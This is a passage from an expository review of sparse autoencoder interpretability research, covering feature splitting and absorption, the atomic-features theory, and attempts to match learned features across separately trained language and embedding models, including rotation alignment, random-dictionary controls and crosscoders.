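A small dictionary may have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. People have words for both mathematics and algebra, so splitting would do no harm if the larger dictionary also kept the broad feature, but the broad feature often disappears. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation, and repeats the common view that enlarging an SAE makes the problem worse.

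In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a related failure that is harder to notice. They studied how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word, because the right answer is known for every word. One dictionary of about 16,000 features has a feature that seems to stand for "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for the word "short" is active instead.

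The "short" feature contains the missing information. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But it is about five times as strong on this word, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off impaired the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature did. After the researchers removed the probe direction from it, switching it off had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the narrow feature has absorbed part of the broad one.

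Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions s and t, each of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is s + t. Reconstructing this activation with two separate features takes a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature along (s + t)/√2 gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. The feature for s still activates on other words starting with S, so it now means "starts with S, unless the word is *short*". Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

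Absorption appeared in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), average rates reached about 0.35. The true rate is probably higher, because the metric counts only cases where a single other feature clearly takes over and the main feature is completely inactive. The review also cautions that the mathematical argument for absorption covers one narrow family of dictionaries, so it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs anything. When two models are compared, absorption could make one shared concept look like two different ones, because each dictionary's feature for that concept may miss different words.

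### Moving features between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) questioned whether SAEs find a canonical list of features, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If adding a feature lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary was missing that information. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error, so the researchers used 0.7 as the cutoff. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features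 in the second-smallest dictionary are missing from the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, but it is only weak evidence against a fixed list of features. The other 57% of the features have a close counterpart, and a dictionary with room for only 768 features would have to omit some even if the list were fixed.

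Evidence that some SAE features can be split into smaller parts is more of a problem for the hypothesis. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one, which the sparsity penalty favours. To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It rebuilds each direction from about four of its own 2,304 directions. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.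 The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the unexplained variance may be specific to each feature. For example, "famous German scientist" describes both Einstein and Max Planck, so a model that can tell them apart must represent something else about Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical features exist. They studied only two models and did not test very large dictionaries.

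### The atomic theory

Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a fixed list of features could produce all of this variation. They start from one postulate, a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis:

f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the vector that the model computes for a text x. Each of the M columns of A is the direction of one concept, and z(x) lists the strength of each concept in the text. At most K strengths are positive, and the rest are zero. The postulate also requires that clearly different sparse lists of strengths never give nearly the same vector, because otherwise the concepts could not be recovered from f(x). Peng and colleagues call the M concepts atomic features, or atoms.

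The first theorem concerns any alternative dictionary that also reconstructs every f(x) exactly. Such a dictionary needs at least K active features per text. If it has the same M and K, it must contain the same features in a different order. If it has fewer than M features, it must use at least 2K of them for some text.

The theorem requires the strengths to be "rich", meaning that every set of K atoms must occur together in some texts, with strengths that vary freely enough to fill all K dimensions. This rules out the blue-square problem, because if blueness and squareness vary separately in strength, a single "blue square" direction cannot rebuild both a pale blue perfect square and a deep blue square with rounded corners. But ordinary concepts probably violate the condition. A text about cheddar is also about cheese, so a set of atoms that includes "cheddar" but not "cheese" never occurs.

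The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, is closer to practice. It covers dictionaries that have fewer than M features and rebuild the activations only approximately. Rank the atoms from most to least common in the training text. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active in a text, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms after the m-th. A dictionary of m features, trained with the right sparsity and close enough to the lowest possible loss, recovers every atom for which

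pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger dictionaries recover more of the list, starting with the most common atoms. The theorem assumes that any two atoms sometimes occur apart.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk from the window every day and wants a very small vocabulary for describing the view. The word "sidewalktree" would save space in the vocabulary and shorten most descriptions. But a tree on its own would have to be called a "nosidewalk sidewalktree", so the vocabulary would again need two words, and describing a tree would take both of them instead of one. "Tree" and "sidewalk" therefore work better if the two sometimes appear separately. They suggest that similar pressure may explain why nearly all human languages have words for things like rivers and knees.

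This could produce convergence, since learners that have to describe the world briefly would end up with the same concepts. But it depends on vocabulary space being scarce. Someone with room for a third word could have "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree", and would use fewer words on average. The theory avoids this by capping the number of active features at K, with no reward for using fewer.

### Parents and children

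If a child concept such as "cheddar" never occurs without its parent, "cheese", the recovery principle no longer applies directly. Let z₁ and a₁ be the parent's strength and direction, and z₂ and a₂ the child's. For any number λ,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂) a₁ + z₂ (a₂ − λa₁)

so a dictionary can replace the child's direction with a₂ − λa₁, adjust the parent's strength, and still rebuild the activation exactly. For positive λ, both features remain active on the same texts as before. The direction of the child is therefore not unique, but the set of texts in which it is active is.

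Absorption corresponds to λ = −1. When the two strengths are equal, the parent's strength becomes zero in every text that contains the child, and the child's direction becomes a₂ + a₁. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, every feature had a strength of 1, so the SAE could use this solution. Peng and colleagues instead assume that the child is sometimes much stronger than its parent. Any negative λ would then require a negative strength, which an SAE cannot produce. Under this assumption, they prove in their third theorem that a large enough dictionary recovers both parents and children. Much of the disagreement between the two papers seems to be about whether real models satisfy the assumption, which is an empirical question.

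### The tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole text into a single vector so that software can compare texts by meaning. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, in nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 features.

The first prediction is that many features of a small dictionary reappear in every larger one. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of features for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger sizes. Matching features by when they are active instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. As the theory predicts, common features were more likely to persist than rare ones.

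Persistence across sizes is a fairly easy test to pass. Principal components would pass it perfectly, because the first 1,024 include the first 512. The theory also doesn't predict a figure near 70%, and a much lower one would have been consistent with the theorem. If the frequency of the i-th atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows as √m, where m is the number of features, so going from 4,096 to 131,072 features raises it less than sixfold.

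Changing the training text is a better test, because principal components depend heavily on the data. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five mixtures of text: the full collection, the datasets built from Wikipedia, most of the remaining datasets, and two random groups of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched, depending on which two mixtures were compared. For principal components, the median match rate was 1% and the rate never exceeded 15%, so similarity between the texts is unlikely to explain all of the agreement between features. However, eight of the ten pairs of mixtures share datasets, which could be raising their agreement.

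Some differences between SAEs trained on different texts may be unavoidable. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, and reports that an SAE violates more of these conditions on text that is less like its training data. For example, a feature for French loan words is rarely active on the SAE's training text but very often active on French Wikipedia, including every time a feature for "as" or "like" is active. Training an SAE on French would favor dividing up the same activations differently.

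The third prediction is that broad features lost to splitting return in large enough dictionaries. The researchers looked for the single feature that best identified each category in three hierarchies: the first letters of words, the locations of cities, and the classification of species. At every level of each hierarchy, the best features were most accurate, on average, in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features. For the cities, the researchers had to embed questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because no dictionary reliably had a feature for the continent without the question.

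The clearest example of a returning feature is "starts with a" in the Gemini model. This table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which the best "starts with a" feature was active:

| Dictionary size | Active features per text | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

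Peng and colleagues explain this pattern with the concepts "pet", "cat" and "dog". With room for one feature, an SAE learns a mixture of all three that is active for every pet. With room for two, it learns "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", and neither feature is active for both animals. With room for three, it can learn each concept separately. It then needs two active features for each text instead of one, so a large dictionary won't help separate the concepts if it allows too few active features.

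In the table, the number of active features rises with dictionary size. When the researchers allowed 128 active features at every size, the dip in the middle disappeared. Splitting may therefore depend more on excessive sparsity than on size. That would fit Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser dictionaries have more absorption. It may also explain some of the Leask results, since those GPT-2 dictionaries used only 35 to 44 active features on average at every size. But allowing more active features sharply reduced agreement between seeds in the Pythia-70M experiments described in the previous section.

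Peng and colleagues also rebuilt features of small dictionaries from those of the largest one. They broke down a vague "transform" feature from a 4,096-feature dictionary into features for the word itself, electrical transformers, the *Transformers* films and toys, and a few other things. Leask and colleagues did the reverse, rebuilding a large dictionary's features from a smaller set. Both decompositions give readable parts, so we can't use readability to decide which dictionary contains the most basic features.

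### Comparing the overlap figures

At first sight, it is hard to see how about 70% of features can survive five changes of size when Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% survive a change of seed. Putting the experiments side by side removes most of the conflict:

| Source | What changed | Model | Dictionary size | What had to match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
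| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder | About 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Seed | Gemini embedding | 4,096 | Decoder | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Seed | Gemini embedding | 32,768 | Decoder | 54.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | Size (five larger dictionaries) | Gemini embedding | 4,096 | Decoder | 72.6% |
| Peng and colleagues | Size (two larger dictionaries) | Gemini embedding | 32,768 | Decoder | 48.5% |
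| Peng and colleagues | Training text | Both embedding models | 16,384 | Decoder | 26–59% |

Dictionary size probably explains most of the gap between about 70% and 42%, since larger dictionaries agree less across seeds. The higher figure comes from dictionaries of 4,096 features and the lower one from dictionaries of 32,768.

Paulo and Belrose's matching rule is also stricter, because Peng and colleagues compared only decoders for these figures. A feature from a small dictionary has more possible partners in a larger one. The 2,974 persistent Gemini features make up 72.6% of the 4,096-feature dictionary, but the same number would make up only 2.3% of the largest. A large dictionary can therefore contain most of a small one's features and still consist mainly of features that change from run to run.

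Sparsity is harder to assess across models. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 in the 4,096-feature dictionaries reduced persistence to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron. Even 128 active features is sparse compared with the few thousand dimensions of the embeddings.

The type of model may also matter. Many of the unstable features in GPT-2 responded to fragments of words, which help a model predict the next token but usually contribute little to the meaning of a whole text. An embedding model might therefore have fewer such features. Peng and colleagues suggest repeating their tests on the internal activations of language models, which would help show whether this is true.

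At 32,768 features, 48.5% of features persist in both larger dictionaries and 54.5% survive a new seed. So at this size, using a larger dictionary seems to lose few features beyond those that a new seed would lose anyway. At 512 features, 91.8% survive a new seed but only 59.2% persist in all the larger sizes. This is roughly what we would expect if very small dictionaries learn the same mixtures across seeds and larger ones break them up.

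### What the atomic theory leaves open

The three tests assume the linear postulate, and their success does not prove it. As with stability across seeds, SAEs might keep finding the same frequent, strong directions even if the activations were only partly a sum of discrete concepts. The theory also requires training to come close enough to the lowest possible loss. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 SAEs trained on artificial data recovered all the known features, and they matched only a small share of them despite nearly perfect reconstruction. But recovering every feature is a much stricter standard than recovering the most common ones, and Peng and colleagues had more success in their simulations.

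Peng and colleagues changed the SAE's training text but kept the same embedding model, so any directions it uses for cheese or jazz also stayed the same. Agreement between the dictionaries shows that the method can find some of the same directions from different samples of text. Even complete agreement would not show that a model trained on different text would have learned the same concepts, which is what the convergence claim predicts.

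The paper does compare its two models. The abstract of a related version, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, lists features shared between embedding models as a fourth prediction. Directions in the two models' spaces are not directly comparable, so the researchers matched features by the correlation of their activation strengths across 89 million shared texts. Between the dictionaries of 131,072 features, there were about 11,000 matches (8% of each dictionary) at a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) at a correlation of at least 0.5. Matched features included those for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and half-angle identities in trigonometry. Larger dictionaries had more matches, but the matched share generally fell. Peng and colleagues' seed comparisons stop at 32,768 features and use directions rather than activation strengths, so it is unclear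 how far 8% is below the ceiling.

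## Matching features between separately trained language models

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published an early comparison of features between models in *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023). They trained SAEs on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found that many features matched features of a second one-layer model. They took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description, but they thought the matches suggested that "features have some existence beyond individual models". This is a cautious version of the convergence claim, and the evidence for it comes from only two tiny models.

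Bricken and colleagues paired features from two models by running the same text through both and looking for features that were active on the same tokens. This method works even when the models' activations differ in size. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 numbers and Pythia-160M's have 768, so the cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. Most later work also pairs features by the tokens they are active on, which in practice limits it to models that split text into tokens in the same way.

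### Pairing, filtering and comparing

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) also used such pairs to examine whether two models arrange their feature directions in the same way. For example, if both models have features for kings, queens and rivers, one sign of a shared arrangement would be that "king" is closer to "queen" than to "river" in both.

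Researchers ran 30,000 tokens of web text through the Pythia models and 22,500 through Google's Gemma models. They matched each feature in one model to the feature in the other model whose strength had the highest correlation with its own across tokens.

They then removed a large share of these pairs. They dropped features whose five strongest activations included a space, a line break or a common punctuation mark, because such features seldom matched sensibly. For example, a feature active on the "!" in "I am BOB!" might respond to names, while one active on the "!" in "that cat ate!" might respond to food. They also dropped pairs whose two features shared no word among their five strongest activations, pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and cases where several features had the same partner.

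The decoder directions of the remaining pairs form two matrices, X and Y, with one member of pair i in row i of each. Lan and colleagues compared the matrices in two ways. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each matrix to its main directions of variation, then finds the vectors a and b that maximize the correlation between Xa and Yb. It repeats this for further vectors and averages the correlations. A score near 1 means a linear map takes one set of directions to the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two features within each model, then checks whether the two lists of distances have the same ranking.

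Rotating the activation space does not change either score. For a baseline, Lan and colleagues randomly shuffled the pairs and recomputed the scores.

| Models | Layers | Share of features kept | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | 12 and 12 | About 50% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | Typically 20% | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 2 and 3 | 10% | 0.35 | – |
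| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.30 | – |

In the two Gemma comparisons, shuffled pairs scored about 0.01 on SVCCA and almost exactly zero on RSA. For the Pythia models and for the two generations of Gemma, nearly every pair of layers scored above its shuffled baseline (p ≤ 0.01). The exceptions were pairs that included either model's first layer, which did not reliably score above the baseline. Middle layers matched best. Layers 2 and 3 of the six-layer Pythia-70M were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the twelve-layer Pythia-160M.

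RSA scores are much lower than SVCCA scores. SVCCA allows any linear map, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others, while RSA compares the rank order of the distances between features, which such a map can change. High RSA scores are also harder to get in a high-dimensional space, because unrelated directions are almost equally far apart. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine of c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so cosines between −0.02 and 0.02, the typical range for unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B, give distances between 1.40 and 1.43. Most of the ranking therefore depends on tiny differences, and two models can have a low RSA score even if their features have largely the same close neighbours.

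### Emotions, countries and months

Lan and colleagues also scored groups of features with related meanings. They asked GPT-4 for lists of words on a topic, edited the lists by hand, and selected features whose strongest activations were on those words. The table gives SVCCA scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70M against layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B against layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. The scores in brackets are for shuffled pairs within the same group.

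| Group | Pythia features | Pythia score | Gemma features | Gemma score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

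All of these score significantly higher than the shuffled pairs at the 5% level, except countries in Gemma (p = 0.07). Small groups get higher scores by chance, as the bracketed figures show, so the groups can't be ranked by score alone.

The emotions result is less impressive on inspection. The most common word in the Pythia group is "free", which accounts for four of the 24 features in the smaller model and five in the larger. "Pain" accounts for another four in each. Features for "free" probably lie near one another in both models, which would raise the score even if the two models arranged the emotions differently. Groups of related features also score higher than random sets of the same size, but this is a weak test because features picked at random from two models will mostly be mismatched. Lan and colleagues suggest comparing the groups with equally well-correlated pairs that are unrelated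 to one another, which would better test whether meaning matters.

Month names had the highest RSA score of any group in the Pythia comparison, at 0.76, followed by emotions at 0.46. Countries scored only 0.10. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that found month features arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, three models from different organisations. If twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring months are 0.52 apart and opposite months, such as January and July, are 2 apart, so the distances differ enough for their ranking to be meaningful.

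The circle of months is a good candidate for a shared abstraction because it is low-dimensional, recurs across models and matches how people think of the year. But months are a human convention, and people write about them in order, so all three models could have learned the circle from the same writing habits. Its recurrence is therefore weak evidence that a learner trained without human text would find it.

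### How much the surviving pairs show

Lan and colleagues report that filtering typically leaves about 20% of feature pairs. The share is lower for the Pythia models, averaging about 4,400 of 32,768 features (13%) across the 55 combinations of layers, with a range of 6% to 23%. For the layers in the table of word groups, the share is 15%.

A high score for the remaining feature pairs is informative because two features can be active on the same words without their directions being arranged in the same way relative to other features. It suggests that where two models have features for the same words, a linear map could carry at least part of one model's arrangement over to the other.

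But the score can't show that the models share most of their features, because the procedure removes features without a good partner before computing it. In the Pythia comparison in the first table, one filter, which removes features that share a partner, raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. The filters also favour features tied to particular words, since a pair must share a word to be kept. With 30,000 tokens, a feature active on one token in 10,000 is active about three times, so the best match for a rare feature may depend on a few coincidences.

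The missing 80% or more is equally hard to interpret, since even dictionaries trained on the same model disagree about many features. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that models learn "weakly universal" features, meaning features with similar relations to one another. They say the unmatched regions don't show that the models differ.

As a control, they also compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with SAEs trained on a copy of the model that had random weights everywhere except the embedding layer. The similarity scores were very low, and they took this as a sign that the method picks up what models learn, rather than just patterns in the text.

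The control supports that conclusion only weakly. Just 1% of pairs survived the filters, so the low scores are based on very few features. The SAEs in this experiment were trained on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the Pythia SAEs in the main experiments. With SAEs of this quality, only 2 to 4% of pairs survived even when both models were trained. When Lan and colleagues trained two such SAEs on the real Pythia-70M with different seeds, the average SVCCA score between the same layers was 0.376. This is higher than in the control, which is some evidence that training matters. Measuring how much agreement comes from the text alone would require comparing two random networks with each other, because both receive the same tokens and could yield features for individual words.

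### A Transformer and a Mamba

Lan and colleagues compared models that were all Transformers, the design behind most current language models. Convergence is a claim about a wide variety of learners, so a comparison between designs is more informative. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. A Transformer lets each token draw on all earlier tokens directly, through a mechanism called attention. Mamba reads from left to right and keeps a running summary of fixed size, the state h, which it updates at every token i:

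hᵢ = F_a(cᵢ) · hᵢ₋₁ + F_b(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is computed from the current token and a few tokens before it, F_a controls how much of the old state the model keeps, and F_b controls what it adds.

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They recorded every feature's strength on a million tokens, and for each Pythia feature i they found the highest correlation with any Mamba feature j in any layer:

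ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where v is the list of a feature's strengths on all the tokens. With about 590,000 Mamba features to choose from, some will correlate with a given Pythia feature by luck. To measure this, they repeated the search with random dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. They also ran it on another Pythia model trained with a different seed, and on a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

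| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random dictionary | Below 0.2 |
| Features of Mamba | 0.681 |
| Features of Pythia trained with another seed | 0.725 |
| Features of new SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |

More than 55% of Pythia features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.7, and more than 25% had one above 0.95. Individual neurons matched much less well, with an average best correlation of 0.291 and fewer than 15% above 0.4. So the similarity between the models is fairly hard to see until an SAE has separated their activations into features.

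The last two rows make this study more informative than most. The average correlation is 0.319 below a perfect 1. Changing only the SAE accounts for 0.194 of that gap, retraining the model adds 0.081, and switching to Mamba adds another 0.044. The gap can't be divided exactly by cause, but on this measure changing the architecture seems to matter less than the unreliability of the SAEs. For more than 60% of the features, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best in the other Pythia model.

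Matched features also tended to be at the same relative depth. A feature in layer l of Pythia usually had its best match near layer 2l of Mamba, which has twice as many layers. For example, both models have a feature for the phrase "more or less", in layer 6 of Pythia and layer 12 of Mamba.

Wang and colleagues warn that a higher correlation doesn't always mean a closer match in meaning. Complex features tend to have lower correlations even when they seem to represent the same thing, which is one reason to compare each feature's score with its score in the reseeded Pythia. A feature for one particular word can easily reach 0.95, since any model that represents the current word could have a matching feature. The random dictionary doesn't control for this, because its features don't track words.

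The two models also share a tokenizer and training data, the Pile, a large public collection of text. This helps isolate the effect of the models' design, but it leaves open whether their features agree because they reflect structure in the world or because both models learned from the same text.

Similar features could still take part in different computations, so Wang and colleagues also compared how the two models perform induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the model should predict "Dursley". The researchers found that the parts of Mamba responsible for this are similar in structure to the corresponding parts of a Transformer. The one difference, which they call the off-by-one motif, is that Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position late, while processing the next token. It can do this because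 cᵢ mixes in the preceding tokens. The two models thus seem to use much the same procedure despite their different architectures, at least for induction.

### Why matching features can point in different directions

Two models can have identical features and still store them in completely different coordinates. Suppose a later layer reads an activation x through a set of weights w, by computing w · x. Now rotate every activation and every such set of weights by the same rotation R. The result is the same as before:

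(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x

With some adjustments to the steps that rescale activations, the rotated model makes exactly the same predictions as the original. A feature that pointed along d now points along Rd, where R is the rotation. The angles between the model's features do not change, since (Rd₁) · (Rd₂) = d₁ · d₂. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, d and Rd will usually be almost perpendicular, and little in training pushes two models toward the same rotation.

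In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether an SAE trained on one model works on another, using nine copies of Pythia-70M trained with different seeds. McCann is an independent researcher, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. An SAE trained on one copy failed badly on the others. From the third layer on, its explained variance was negative, so always guessing the average activation would have been more accurate. McCann then used orthogonal Procrustes, a standard method, to find the single rotation that best aligns one model's activations with the other's on the same text. After this rotation, the original SAE reached an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99.

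The fitted rotations looked random. The usual measure of how far a d-dimensional rotation R is from the identity I (no rotation) is ‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2 tr R), where tr R is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation, tr R is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance should be about √1024 = 32. The average for the fitted rotations was 31.99.

This fits the idea that the models share features up to a rotation, but high explained variance is weak evidence for it. In a much smaller model that McCann also studied, the SAE reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and correlations between dimensions as real activations. A rotation that aligns only the main directions of variation might therefore restore the explained variance. It would probably also look random, because the remaining directions would be fitted mostly to noise.

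A better check is whether individual features are active on the same tokens in both models. Without the rotation, the average correlation in Pythia was at most 0.075. With it, the average was 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, and 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. So the rotation recovers a good deal of the correspondence, but far less than the explained variance suggests.

McCann also reports a puzzling result. When he trained a separate SAE on each copy and compared decoder directions without any rotation, at least 99% of features in the intermediate layers had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was above 0.9. If the models differ by a random rotation, the best cosine should be only about 0.16 for dictionaries of this size. McCann concludes that decoder cosines are a misleading measure of universality. A simpler explanation may be that the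 SAEs started from the same random weights and barely moved during training. He drew their training data from only 256 passages of 256 tokens, about 65,000 tokens in all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report that decoder directions can stay near their starting values even in SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. McCann's criticism doesn't apply to Lan and colleagues, who paired features across models by activity and used scores that ignore rotation.

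McCann's forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026) lists findings that would count against the account, such as a pair of models with more than ten billion parameters for which the rotation doesn't help. His largest model has about 70 million. McCann also predicts that rotation will make steering vectors transfer between models, but he doesn't present this as a result. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output, for instance to make it more positive. He found that unrotated vectors had the wrong effects in other copies of Pythia. Testing rotated ones would show whether the matched directions have the same effects in both models.

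The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't specify how models encode abstractions, so it isn't evidence against the hypothesis if two models use different coordinates. If McCann is right, translating between models of the same design requires only a small amount of shared text.

### Features from random networks and random dictionaries

All of these studies rely on SAEs. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues found that SAEs can yield interpretable features even from randomly initialised Transformers. According to Lan and colleagues' summary, these features tend to be simple, such as a feature for a single token. This makes sense because a network with random weights still receives a different vector for each token, and an SAE can pick the tokens out.

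Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but kept part of each SAE fixed at or near random values. One version froze the decoder directions at random values, and another froze the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

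The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as fully trained SAEs on standard tests. Their interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. Single features identified properties such as a text's language or topic with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still treating its residents as French speakers, the soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

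"Soft-frozen" directions can still move up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.8. With 73,728 random starting points in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the nearest one to a given target typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Moving 37 degrees closer would raise this to about 0.67, almost the 0.7 that many studies count as a match. The strictly frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. Their explained variance was about 0.6, compared with 0.85 for a fully trained SAE, and they scored around 0.6 on the factual edits. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. Yet SAEs with random decoder directions matched fully trained ones at identifying topics in at least one setting, probably because a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some useful ones by chance.

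Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71. The TopK type recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. If real models are similar, SAEs trained on two different models could find closely matching features and still miss most of what either model represents.

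Given these controls, finding describable features in two models is no evidence that the models converged. The controls also weaken the evidence from matching single-word features, since two networks might share those without having learned anything.

They do not explain all of the agreement. The GPT-2 experiment with random weights showed that the stability of features across seeds depends largely on training. Wang and colleagues also measured an average correlation below 0.2 for the noise in a random dictionary, far short of 0.681. How much of that gap comes from single words is unknown. Running the same search between Pythia and a Mamba with random weights would help answer this, especially for features like "more or less", which require a model to combine several words.

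## Training one dictionary on several models at once

Dictionaries trained separately on two models may differ even when the models represent the same concepts, which complicates matching their features after training. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a single dictionary on several models together. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, because activations differ in size and coordinates between models, but all the models share one numbered list of features. Feature 500, for example, has a decoder direction in every model, and training pushes it to respond to the same text in all of them. If the models had few concepts in common, we would expect a shared dictionary to fit them much worse than separate dictionaries do.

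The best-known design is the crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe how it works for two models, A and B. Each model's encoder computes a provisional strength for every feature. The crosscoder averages the two sets of strengths, keeps the largest averages, and rebuilds both models' activations from them. The lengths of a feature's two decoder directions show how much it contributes to each model:

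Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 means feature i contributes about equally to both models, and a value near 1 means it contributes almost only to A.

This loss favours shared features, because a single dictionary entry that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error for both. A feature can look shared even when only one model has the concept. Suppose model A represents cheddar and brie separately, while model B represents only cheese. Texts about cheddar are also about cheese, so A's cheddar feature helps predict B's activations. The crosscoder will therefore give B a "cheddar" direction that is actually B's direction for cheese.

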